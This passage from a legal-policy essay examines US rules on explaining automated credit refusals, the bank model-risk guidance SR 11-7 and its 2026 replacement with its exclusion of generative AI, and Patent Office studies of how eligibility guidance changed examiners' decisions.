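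In *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of communication, culture and technology at Georgetown University, examines the role of human dignity in the European rule. A concern for dignity explains why having a person involved might seem valuable even if it doesn't improve the decision. In another article, Jones argues that laws centered on automation neglect how people and machines work together, and that humans "will always be in the loop" somewhere. She compares such laws to the automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied in 1983, whose designers meant to help operators but made their work harder.

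This criticism applies better to the later texts than to the French law. The Tricot commission and the French Parliament both had a way to require an explanation of a computer's reasoning regardless of who or what had made the decision. In 1995 and again in 2016, EU legislators guaranteed an explanation only for solely automated decisions, although broader models were available. That choice comes closer to avoidable lock-in than the original ban does, and they have partly reversed it with the AI Act.

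Regulators did much less to shape the category of solely automated decisions than the Copyright Office did to shape the human authorship rule. They did not invent the category, and given the regulation's structure, the Court might well have read Article 22 as a prohibition without them. They mainly made it risky for organizations to use a nominal human reviewer at a time when the legislation did not define human involvement. In the UK, defining it is now partly up to ministers, who can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

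## The record in consumer credit: scoring systems and reasons for refusal

In the US, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the lender's reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Congress created that duty in 1976, and regulators applied it to AI in 2022 without a new statute. Regulators had already explained how to find the reasons behind a credit score, but their methods were based on a scorecard that adds up points for a few separate factors.

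### Regulation B and the first scorecards

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, and income from public assistance, and required lenders to explain refusals. The Federal Reserve Board implemented both laws through a legislative rule called Regulation B. In 2011 this responsibility passed to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reissued the regulation with only technical changes, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

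Credit scoring was still new when the Board was writing its rules. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, calls it "a relatively young science" in the mid-1970s. Pasquale (2025) writes in *Data Access and AI Explainability* that by the 1960s the company Fair Isaac had begun to assign points to different parts of people's credit histories. A very simple scorecard of this kind starts everyone at 800 points and subtracts 25 for each late payment or credit inquiry, so someone with two late payments and one inquiry scores 725.

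Despite the ban on age discrimination, lenders could still use age in a scoring system that met the Board's definition of statistically sound. Under the current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
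2. Its purpose is to evaluate applicants' creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
3. Its developers built and validated it using accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

Any other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system". A lender may buy a scoring system from another company, but must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that test, it counts as a judgmental system for that lender, even if it still qualifies for other lenders.

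The category mainly affects how a lender may use age. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* describes this as the purpose of the definition. A qualifying system can award points for age directly, as long as people aged 62 and over get at least as many as the most favored younger group. If a scorecard gives applicants in their twenties 5 points for age and those in their forties 15, it must give a 70-year-old at least 15. In a judgmental system, the lender can consider age only as it bears on another fact about the applicant. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* explains that such a lender cannot turn someone down for being 60, but can ask whether their retirement income will support the loan.

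None of the four conditions specifies a kind of model, so a neural network trained on past borrowers can meet them. Checking how a network treats age is harder than checking a scorecard, where anyone can look up the points for each age group. In a network, age may raise one applicant's score and lower another's, depending on the rest of their files. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that bank supervisors rescinded their separate 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring in April 2026. The rescission did not change this definition.

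The judgmental category fits newer technology less well. If a bank has a language model read and decide applications, and never validates the model statistically, the bank has a judgmental system even though no person exercises any judgment. The official commentary requires the bank's reasons to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but in this case no person makes the decision.

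### What the notice must contain

A lender takes "adverse action" when it refuses to grant credit on roughly the terms requested, closes an account, worsens one customer's terms, or refuses to raise a credit limit. Exceptions include cases where the customer accepts a counteroffer or has already fallen behind on the account. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

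The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain refusals, and to show rejected applicants where their credit was weak, according to a committee passage quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The committee's examples of useful reasons were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt. Each is a single fact that an applicant can understand without knowing anything else about the system.

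The CFPB's commentary on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must name the factors it actually used, even ones that look odd, such as "age of automobile". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

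A lender that buys a score from another company must still give its own reasons for refusing credit. Federal law separately requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but those factors do not count as the lender's reasons. US applicants are therefore less likely to face the gap that the Court of Justice closed in *SCHUFA*, where neither the lender nor the scoring company would explain the score.

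### Two lawful answers for one applicant

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons for refusal from a scorecard. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

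Take an applicant who scores 105 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 130:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job tenure | 20 | 38 | 18 | 28 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 45 | 0 | 62 | 17 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 22 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| Debt | 30 | 27 | −3 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 132 | 27 | 140 | 35 |

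If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the main reason for refusal is job tenure, followed by inquiries, and credit history is not a reason. If it compares them with all applicants, credit history is the main reason by a wide margin. The lender could legally send a notice based on either comparison.

Both answers are accurate. In this example, people who barely pass also have short credit histories but make up for them with longer job tenure and fewer inquiries. Matching them on those two factors would raise the applicant's score by 30 points to 135. Matching the average applicant on credit history and job tenure would raise it by 25 points to exactly 130.

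The methods work because a scorecard only adds. Call the applicant's points on the four factors *s*₁ to *s*₄ and a comparison group's averages *m*₁ to *m*₄. The gap between the group's average total and the applicant's total is then

(*m*₁ − *s*₁) + (*m*₂ − *s*₂) + (*m*₃ − *s*₃) + (*m*₄ − *s*₄)

and each shortfall is one factor's exact share of that gap. Gaining 18 points for job tenure also raises the total by 18, whatever the applicant's other answers are.

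### What breaks when factors interact

Suppose a model takes off 30 points only if an applicant has both a short job tenure and several recent inquiries. An applicant with at most one of these problems scores 140, while an applicant with both scores 110 and fails.

The commentary's methods cannot determine how many points that last applicant lost because of short job tenure, since they compare points for each factor and this model has no separate points for job tenure. A longer tenure would restore all 30 points, but so would fewer inquiries. Attributing 30 points to each factor gives a total of 60, twice what the applicant lost. If the comparison starts from someone with neither problem, the answer for job tenure is zero, because a short tenure alone does not lower the score.

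A different problem arises when a model has so many inputs that a short list of reasons explains little of a refusal. Pasquale describes a hypothetical lender that trains a model on 500 data points about each of 100,000 people, including their grocery purchases, music playlists, website visits and arrest records. If an applicant to that lender fell 25 points short and the shortfall were spread evenly across the inputs, each would account for 0.05 points, and four reasons would explain less than 1% of the shortfall. Real models spread it less evenly, but four reasons can still leave most of it unexplained.

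### How lenders get four reasons out of a complex model

A common solution is to use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. A lender treats the inputs as the members and the applicant's lost points as the amount to divide:

1. Choose a reference group, such as applicants just above the pass mark.
2. Take one person from the group and record the model's score for them.
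3. Replace that person's details with the applicant's, one input at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step.
4. Repeat this in other orders and with other people from the group, then average the changes for each input.
5. Rank the inputs by the points they cost and put the top few into words for the notice.

In the example of the interacting factors, whichever problem comes first takes off no points, and whichever comes second takes off 30. Averaging the two orders gives each problem 15 points, which adds up to the correct total of 30.

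On an ordinary scorecard the order makes no difference, and this procedure gives exactly the shortfalls in the table. Using people just above the pass mark as the reference group reproduces the commentary's first method, and using all applicants reproduces the second. The commentary also allows any other method with "substantially similar" results, so a lender can reasonably argue that Shapley values qualify. The argument is weaker for a model whose factors interact, because the two original methods then give no result for comparison.

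The numbers can also be misread. An applicant who learns that job tenure and inquiries each lowered the score by 15 points might think that both have to improve, when improving either one would be enough. Swapping details between people can create an impossible person, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history, whose score means little. With 500 inputs, there are far too many possible orders of the inputs to try them all, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts.

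Overlapping inputs can keep an important reason off the list. If a model measures debt in five similar ways and each lowers the applicant's score by 4 points, debt takes off 20 points in all. Yet a single input for recent inquiries that takes off 6 points would rank first. The lender can fix this by grouping the debt inputs, but broader groups make the reasons vaguer.

Research on these methods has produced mixed results. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately build a discriminatory model that gets innocent-looking explanations, including one that decided German credit cases by gender. But a 2022 study of consumer lending by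 the research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers found that some tools reliably identified what drove a model's refusals, though no tool did best on every test. A lender therefore has to check an explanation tool on its own model before relying on it.

### The CFPB applies the old duty to AI

The CFPB's first advice on AI was relaxed. Its blog post, as summarized in Consumer Compliance Outlook, pointed out that lenders need not explain how a factor affected the result or use any particular list of reasons, and suggested that this flexibility could suit AI.

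In May 2022 the CFPB drew a stricter conclusion from much the same rules. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use a complex algorithm, and therefore may not use one that prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. Lenders cannot defend themselves by claiming that they do not understand their own model. An endnote added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

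In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender cannot tick the closest item on the list if the model used something else. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the notice may have to name the type of shop or goods. Lenders therefore take a risk when they group many inputs under one broad label.

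The shopping example had a precedent in a 2008 case, in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit based partly on purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

Both circulars were guidance, and the CFPB described them as policy statements that imposed no legal requirements. They easily meet the test of copying, because the agency built almost every step of its argument from quotations of Regulation B and its commentary. The 2022 circular even reuses the phrase "age of automobile" as authority on machine learning.

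### Withdrawal in 2025, and a new Regulation B in 2026

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes both circulars on AI.

The CFPB explained its decision in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, that it was cutting back enforcement anyway, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding documents. It gave no reason specific to AI, and wrote that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

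The withdrawal left the underlying legal requirements in place. The statute requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusal. Regulation B rules out notices that say only that the applicant's score was too low, and its commentary requires lenders to name the factors they actually used. Lenders have lost the CFPB's statement that using an opaque model doesn't excuse them from these requirements, along with its examples of reasons that are too vague. A court could reach the same conclusions from the older texts, and state attorneys general can still enforce the law. The larger practical change is probably that lenders have less reason to expect enforcement by the CFPB itself.

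In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, adopting its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments. The amendments took effect on July 21 and did not change the section on notices. A separate rule on the data that lenders collect about small business loans (CFPB, 2026) did not change that section either.

The April rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination if it disproportionately hurt a protected group without good reason. Under the old commentary, neutral factors in scoring systems were open to this challenge. Under the new text, a neutral factor is illegal only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favor or disadvantage a group.

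That makes an honest notice less useful. Suppose a model lowers people's scores for shopping at stores whose customers are mostly from one ethnic group, and the notice names the stores. Before July, a rejected applicant could have used the notice as a starting point for a claim about the model's effects. Under the amended regulation, the applicant would need evidence of intent, which a list of factors is unlikely to provide.

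Fair housing groups sued on May 27, according to the National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Rollback* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will not finish their written arguments until January 12, 2027. The case should show how much weight an old agency reading carries after *Loper Bright*. The Board adopted the effects test in January 1977, within a year of the amendments it was interpreting, and the regulation kept it for 49 years, so the reading was both early and consistent. The CFPB replies that the statute does not mention effects and that the Board relied only on congressional committee reports. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute supports the test.

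### Did the old duty help?

The statute's requirement that lenders give specific reasons would probably have covered AI even if the Board had written nothing about scorecards. The Board and the CFPB had more influence on the form those reasons take, which is a short list of factor names ranked by comparison with an average. Lenders also have a stronger incentive to follow the commentary than ordinary guidance, because the Act protects them from civil liability if they follow it in good faith. A lender can safely use either of the two methods the commentary lists for scorecards, but has to show that any other method, even a better one, produces similar enough results.

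The requirement to give reasons for refusal favors models whose factors a lender can separate. A lender can build such a model, for example by preventing most inputs from interacting, but it may lose some accuracy. That loss could hurt people whom traditional scores serve badly. Consumer Compliance Outlook cites CFPB research that 26 million Americans had no record at the national credit bureaus and another 19 million had too little for a widely used scoring model. But helping them doesn't necessarily require an opaque model. Banking agencies noted in 2019 that lenders could generally explain decisions based on the cash flow in someone's bank account, which is useful evidence about a person with no credit history. And if a lender cannot tell why its model refused someone, it also has trouble knowing whether the model discriminated, which was the Senate committee's original concern.

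The format of the notice is harder to defend. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested telling applicants how different data would have changed the result. This works even when factors interact. The applicant who lost 30 points could learn that a longer job tenure or fewer inquiries would have been enough. Participants at a CFPB event in October 2020 proposed a similar idea, telling rejected applicants what they could do to improve their chances. The CFPB could add this to the commentary after public comment. Until it does, a lender that lists its factors correctly has met its obligation and has little legal reason to offer more.

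## The record in bank supervision: the definition of a model

Consumer credit law requires a lender to explain what its model decided, while bank supervisors care more about whether the model works and what the bank could lose if it doesn't. From April 2011 to April 2026, the main US statement of their expectations was a 21-page document known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", such as a credit score or the value of a bond. Most machine learning in banks fits that description, but a language model that writes letters does not. The supervisors left generative AI out of the document that replaced SR 11-7.

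### From credit scores to models in general

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began with credit scoring. In a May bulletin, the OCC (1997) described problems its examiners had found over several months. Some banks used scorecards for products or regions the scorecards were not built for, and some let staff override the scores too often. The OCC told banks to use each model only for its intended purpose, revalidate it regularly and track how overridden decisions turned out. Credit scoring was more than 50 years old by then, so the guidance was not premature.

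Three years later, the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) extended the advice to computer-based financial models in general, including those that price securities or measure a bank's exposure to interest rates. Several banks had suffered serious damage by relying on wrong estimates or reading too much into a model's results. The OCC also worried about deliberate misuse, because a modest change in the interest-rate volatility a model assumes can hide a trading loss, and senior managers will probably not notice. The OCC therefore wanted people who had not built a model to check it by reviewing its logic, comparing it with other models, and comparing its predictions with what later happened.

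The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, replaced that bulletin (OCC 2011). It repeats the bulletin's description of a model's input, processing and reporting components almost word for word, and adds advice on how to develop, use, document and audit models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

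### What SR 11-7 asked for

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to produce quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, or just an expert's judgment, as long as the output was quantitative. Validation had three parts:

1. *Conceptual soundness.* Reviewers examine the theory, assumptions and data behind the model. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output moves by a sensible amount.
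2. *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank checks that the data and code are still correct, compares the model with alternatives, and studies the cases in which staff overrode it.
3. *Outcomes analysis.* The bank compares the model's estimates with what actually happened.

Suppose a credit model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers, or about 20, will default. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults will usually fall between 11 and 29. If 45 default, the bank has good reason to investigate the model.

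The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people. They need an incentive to find faults, the skill to find them, and enough influence to make the bank change the model. The agencies did not trust a model's users to do this alone, because users seldom question a result that favors them.

The definition did not depend on how a model reached its estimates, so it needed no amendment to cover a neural network that predicts defaults. In a speech on machine learning published by the Federal Reserve (2018), Lael Brainard, then a governor there, pointed banks to SR 11-7 as existing guidance that applied to AI. In 2021 the agencies issued a statement on how the guidance's principles related to systems for detecting money laundering.

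SR 11-7 was only guidance, but it had considerable force in practice. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. That act's definition of "rule" includes a lot of guidance, so the finding does not mean that SR 11-7 bound banks like a regulation. A 2025 OCC bulletin is better evidence of how banks treated it. The agencies had written in 2011 that banks should review each model at least once a year, and the OCC had to tell community banks in the bulletin that this did not require them to validate every model annually.

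### Validating a language model that answers complaints

Suppose a bank licenses a language model from an outside developer to answer customers' complaints. The system reads the complaint, the customer's account history and the bank's policies, and writes a reply that may offer or refuse a refund.

A strict reader could conclude that SR 11-7 does not cover a language model that writes letters for a bank, because its definition of a model requires quantitative estimates and a letter is not one. The language model calculates probabilities for the next word, but the bank uses only the words. The agencies put qualitative approaches outside the scope of SR 11-7, although they still wanted banks to control them rigorously. A cautious bank might validate the language model anyway.

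The bank could partly review the system's conceptual soundness by documenting its purpose, the instructions given to the model, the policies the model uses, and the kinds of complaints that must go to a person. But no theory predicts which sentences the model will write, and the developer may not disclose its training data. For vendor models with hidden workings, the agencies suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The bank could take 200 old complaints, reword each one in five ways without changing the facts, and count how many receive a different remedy. It would also have to run the original wording several times, since a language model can answer the same complaint differently each time.

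Parts of ongoing monitoring also carry over, such as logging every reply and checking that the account data are correct. Controlling changes is harder, because SR 11-7 called for code that only approved people can alter, while the developer may update or withdraw its model. If employees approve each reply, their overrides are useful evidence of where the system goes wrong. If the system sends replies without approval, the bank needs that evidence more but no longer has it.

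Outcomes analysis fits worst because a reply is not a forecast, so there is no later event to compare it with. The bank can count how many customers complain again, but someone who has been wrongly told they are not owed a refund may believe it and not complain again, and the bank would record a success. Having experienced staff grade a sample of replies is better, but it can easily miss rare and serious mistakes. If one reply in 2,000 contains a promise the bank cannot lawfully keep, a sample of 200 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The bank would have to grade about 6,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

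Effective challenge carries over most easily because it does not require a numerical output. Someone outside the complaints department can try to provoke bad replies, and the bank can give that person the authority to switch the system off. The bank may struggle most with competence, because the developer has much of the relevant expertise.

The bank also has to decide what it is validating. SR 11-7 assumed that developers start from a clear statement of a model's purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose language model did not build it for complaints. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of these "multi-purpose bots". If the same model also summarizes loan files, one update could damage both uses. The 2011 guidance provides for this by telling banks to consider risks that could affect several models at the same time.

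### What changed on April 17, 2026

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but covers fewer systems.

| Part of the definition | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" |
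| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What it does | "process input data into quantitative estimates" | The same words |
| Qualitative inputs | Covered if the output is quantitative | Not mentioned |
| Left out | Approaches with qualitative output | Simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it, and generative and agentic AI |

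The agencies did not define "complex", so banks have some freedom to decide which tools count as models. Spreadsheets are an example of how much the category has changed. In 2000 the OCC used spreadsheets as its example of how most models run, and in 2011 the agencies called applications of this kind "particularly prone to model risk". The 2026 definition excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets.

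The guidance still covers ordinary machine learning, because the agencies wrote that its principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies also made conceptual soundness easier to assess for such models. If reviewing a model's theory is impractical, a bank can measure how interpretable the model is or compare it with other models.

Other changes reduce the pressure on banks:

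- The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may still matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or has unusual activities. The 2011 version addressed banks of every size, though it expected less of small ones.
- Model risk now means possible "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation.
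- Banks no longer have a recommended minimum of one review a year.
- The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning formal findings by examiners that a bank must fix something.

The promise not to criticize banks has limits and was not new. The agencies say in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. In 2000 the OCC had written that relying on unvalidated models to manage risk was potentially an unsafe or unsound practice. The footnote also cites regulations, adopted in 2021, in which the agencies had already said that they would not criticize banks for failing to follow any guidance. That policy had therefore formally applied to SR 11-7 for its last five years.

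Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that banks should use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools the guidance does not cover. For the complaint system, this is similar to the agencies' position in 2011, when they wanted rigorous controls on approaches that were not models. However, the exclusion ended an argument over whether language models belonged under SR 11-7.

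### Restraint, or a missing standard?

One view of the exclusion is that supervisors were right to avoid issuing premature guidance. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks' other legal duties and general risk management still apply. On this view, rules based on the chatbots of early 2026 could have dated quickly, and banks might have spent years producing documents that were no longer useful.

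The other American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 fit language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful deployment. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it, so examiners would still ask how a bank controls its language models and banks would have no agreed standard to meet. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) gives this objection some support, citing a Reuters report that by June examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations.

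The agencies had planned to collect evidence first. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the new guidance, promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published in July, still described the request as planned. The request does not appear to have come out by early December, so its questions are unknown. In September, the agencies proposed new guidance on managing outside suppliers, which matters to banks that license language models. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time to respond.

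Meanwhile, other officials had begun to fill the gap. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Some attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked supervisors to drop recent limits on criticizing banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

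On November 4, less than seven months after the exclusion, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining the systems it had left out. The title comes from an executive order that uses the term for what officials used to call AI, so the framework also covers quite ordinary systems. The OCC tells examiners to treat the framework as a "living document" and to adapt it to each bank. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and extensions of model risk management.

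Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. It says some model risk management principles "may be instructive", but that banks may need to adapt them because these systems change often and can give different answers to the same input. The framework also covers only OCC examiners, so it is not yet a standard shared by the three agencies.

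The framework weakens the case for having waited. If the OCC could publish provisional advice in November and promise to update it, the agencies could probably have done something similar in April. They would have had less experience, but banks would have known sooner what examiners might ask.

### Britain and Canada kept AI inside the definition

The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks*, published in 2023 and in force since May 2024, borrows most of the 2011 American definition. It keeps the reference to statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, but replaces "quantitative estimates" with "output" and allows that output to be qualitative, so a system that writes letters can count as a model. The principles apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

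Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The office published its revised guideline, E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks and sets stricter requirements for riskier models. Like the OCC in 2000, the Canadian office divides a model into inputs, processing and results.

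These rules determine whether a bank must list its complaint system as a model, name someone responsible for it and have it independently reviewed. They do not make the system's replies easier to compare with outcomes, so a British bank has to find its own substitute for back-testing, much as an American bank would if it validated the system voluntarily.

### Did SR 11-7 hold banks back?

For models that make predictions, SR 11-7 mostly described work that banks needed to do anyway, since a lender that doesn't check its default forecasts will lose money. The agencies wrote in 2011 that many of the activities they described were already common practice, and separate capital rules explicitly required some large banks to validate their models. But banks would probably have done less independent review without supervisors, because the people who profit from a model have little reason to pay for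 someone to find fault with it.

SR 11-7 plausibly slowed the use of language models, because a validation team that takes outcomes analysis literally would have trouble approving one. But some of the delay was probably useful. A bank that cannot tell how often its complaint system makes unlawful promises has a problem regardless of what supervisory guidance says. Harker (2026) likewise argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use on AI.

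SR 11-7 clearly shaped later rules, since officials in Washington and London reused its wording, but it is a weak example of lock-in. No court or legislature had adopted its definition, and the agencies replaced it without a new statute or formal rulemaking. They could have dropped the three parts of validation but kept them, most likely because they still found them useful. A completely different system would also have been expensive, because banks had already invested in validation staff and model inventories.

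The definition used a system's output to decide whether it needed this kind of control, and that part became outdated. In its November framework, the OCC suggests classifying systems by the harm they could do, how much they can do on their own, and how closely people supervise them. A simple program that follows fixed rules to send payments is usually not a model under the April definition, but the OCC's examiners may now consider it riskier than a sophisticated AI system that only helps employees draft internal documents.

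## Statistics and interviews: what happens when guidance changes

Finding out whether SR 11-7 changed what banks did would require counting their decisions before and after supervisors replaced it. Patents offer much better data for such a comparison, because examiners state the grounds for every refusal.

A change in guidance works as a rough experiment. If an agency rewrites a document and its staff soon start deciding differently while the statute and case law stay the same, the document was probably influencing them and the agency was able to change course. A rewrite that has no effect is harder to interpret. The old document may never have mattered, or staff may be so used to it that they still apply it.

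### The patent office studies its own guidance

*Alice* (2014) led examiners to refuse more software patents as abstract ideas, and in January 2019 the Patent Office told them to apply that category more narrowly. Toole and Pairolero, two economists at the Office, measured what examiners did after each event in *Adjusting to Alice* (2020).

The economists looked at the first office action, an examiner's initial written response to an application, and recorded whether it included a rejection under section 101, the eligibility provision. They chose the first response because later ones also reflect negotiation with the applicant's attorney. They used only applications that predated the event they were studying, so applicants could not have written their claims to suit the new rule. Their main sample for *Alice* had 1,027,924 applications.

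Rejections can rise for reasons unrelated to *Alice*, so the study compared two groups of technologies. The affected group was 33 patent classes that had come up in court cases about abstract ideas, with a third of the applications. The comparison group was 382 classes, such as footwear, bridges and fishing equipment, that had not come up in eligibility cases.

| | Affected classes | Other classes |
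|---|---|---|
| First actions with an eligibility rejection, before *Alice* | 21.1% | 5.4% |
| The same, after *Alice* | 28.3% | 6.2% |
| Variance between examiners, before *Alice* | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| The same, after *Alice* | 0.123 | 0.030 |

The rejection rate rose by 7.2 percentage points in the affected classes and 0.8 points in the others, a difference of about 6.5 points. After adjusting for the examiner, the technology class, the month and the breadth of the claims, the economists attributed 4.7 points to *Alice*. The effect was larger for applications written in more abstract language. The increase over 18 months was 31% relative to the rejection rate just before the decision.

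They also measured how much examiners differed by calculating the share of each examiner's first actions that included an eligibility rejection, then taking the variance of those shares within each technology class. A variance of 0.091 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on who read the application. In the 18 months after *Alice*, the variance in the affected classes rose by 26% relative to the comparison group.

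Some of that variance is chance, since an examiner who has handled only a few applications can have a very high or low rate. The problem grew over time because fewer applications from before *Alice* remained. When the economists left out 2016, the estimated increase in variance fell by about a third.

The 2019 guidance reversed much of this. One year later, the likelihood of an eligibility rejection in the affected classes had fallen by 25%, and the variance between examiners by 44%. The Office had also issued a memo in April 2018 about how to decide whether part of a claim is conventional. On average, it lowered the probability of rejection by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for the 2019 guidance, and had no distinct effect on variance.

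The USPTO had an interest in this result, and its press release presented the study as evidence that the agency's own actions had made eligibility decisions more predictable. But the patent scholar Dennis Crouch found the same sudden drop in a separate dataset of several million rejections, which he identified by searching the text of office actions. Crouch (2026) points out in *Sixteen Years of §101* that no Supreme Court or Federal Circuit decision had changed the underlying law.

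The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to an article on JD Supra, the rejection rate in the affected classes was about 35% in March 2018, 28% at the start of January 2019 and 18% after the guidance. The rate was already falling before the guidance, so the estimate of 11.6 points may include some of that earlier decline.

The figures for *Alice* are probably too low. The law firm Fenwick objects in *New USPTO Study Examines the Effects of Alice and USPTO Guidelines* that the economists counted every section 101 rejection, including formal ones that an applicant could fix by adding the word "non-transitory" to a claim. The affected group was also very broad, including elevators, battery charging and drugs, where *Alice* rarely matters. Among examiners who handle business methods, Crouch found that the share of rejections citing section 101 rose from 30–40% before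 *Alice* to about 90% after it, then fell to about 50% after the 2019 guidance.

The study stops at the first office action, so it cannot show how many applicants eventually got patents or whether courts upheld them. *Patent Law 101* covers every eligibility decision the Federal Circuit made up to 2023. The court assigns judges at random, and panels with a majority of strict judges were roughly twice as likely to find a patent ineligible as panels with a majority of lenient ones. The Office made its examiners more consistent, but the outcome for an owner who later has to defend a patent still depends on which judges hear the case.

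### The same guidance, with more rejections

The 2019 guidance stayed in force, but rejections started rising again in 2021. Crouch checked whether applicants had moved into riskier technologies and found that this did not explain the increase. He suspects that a change of leadership caused it, because the director who issued the guidance wanted fewer rejections and a later one favored closer scrutiny.

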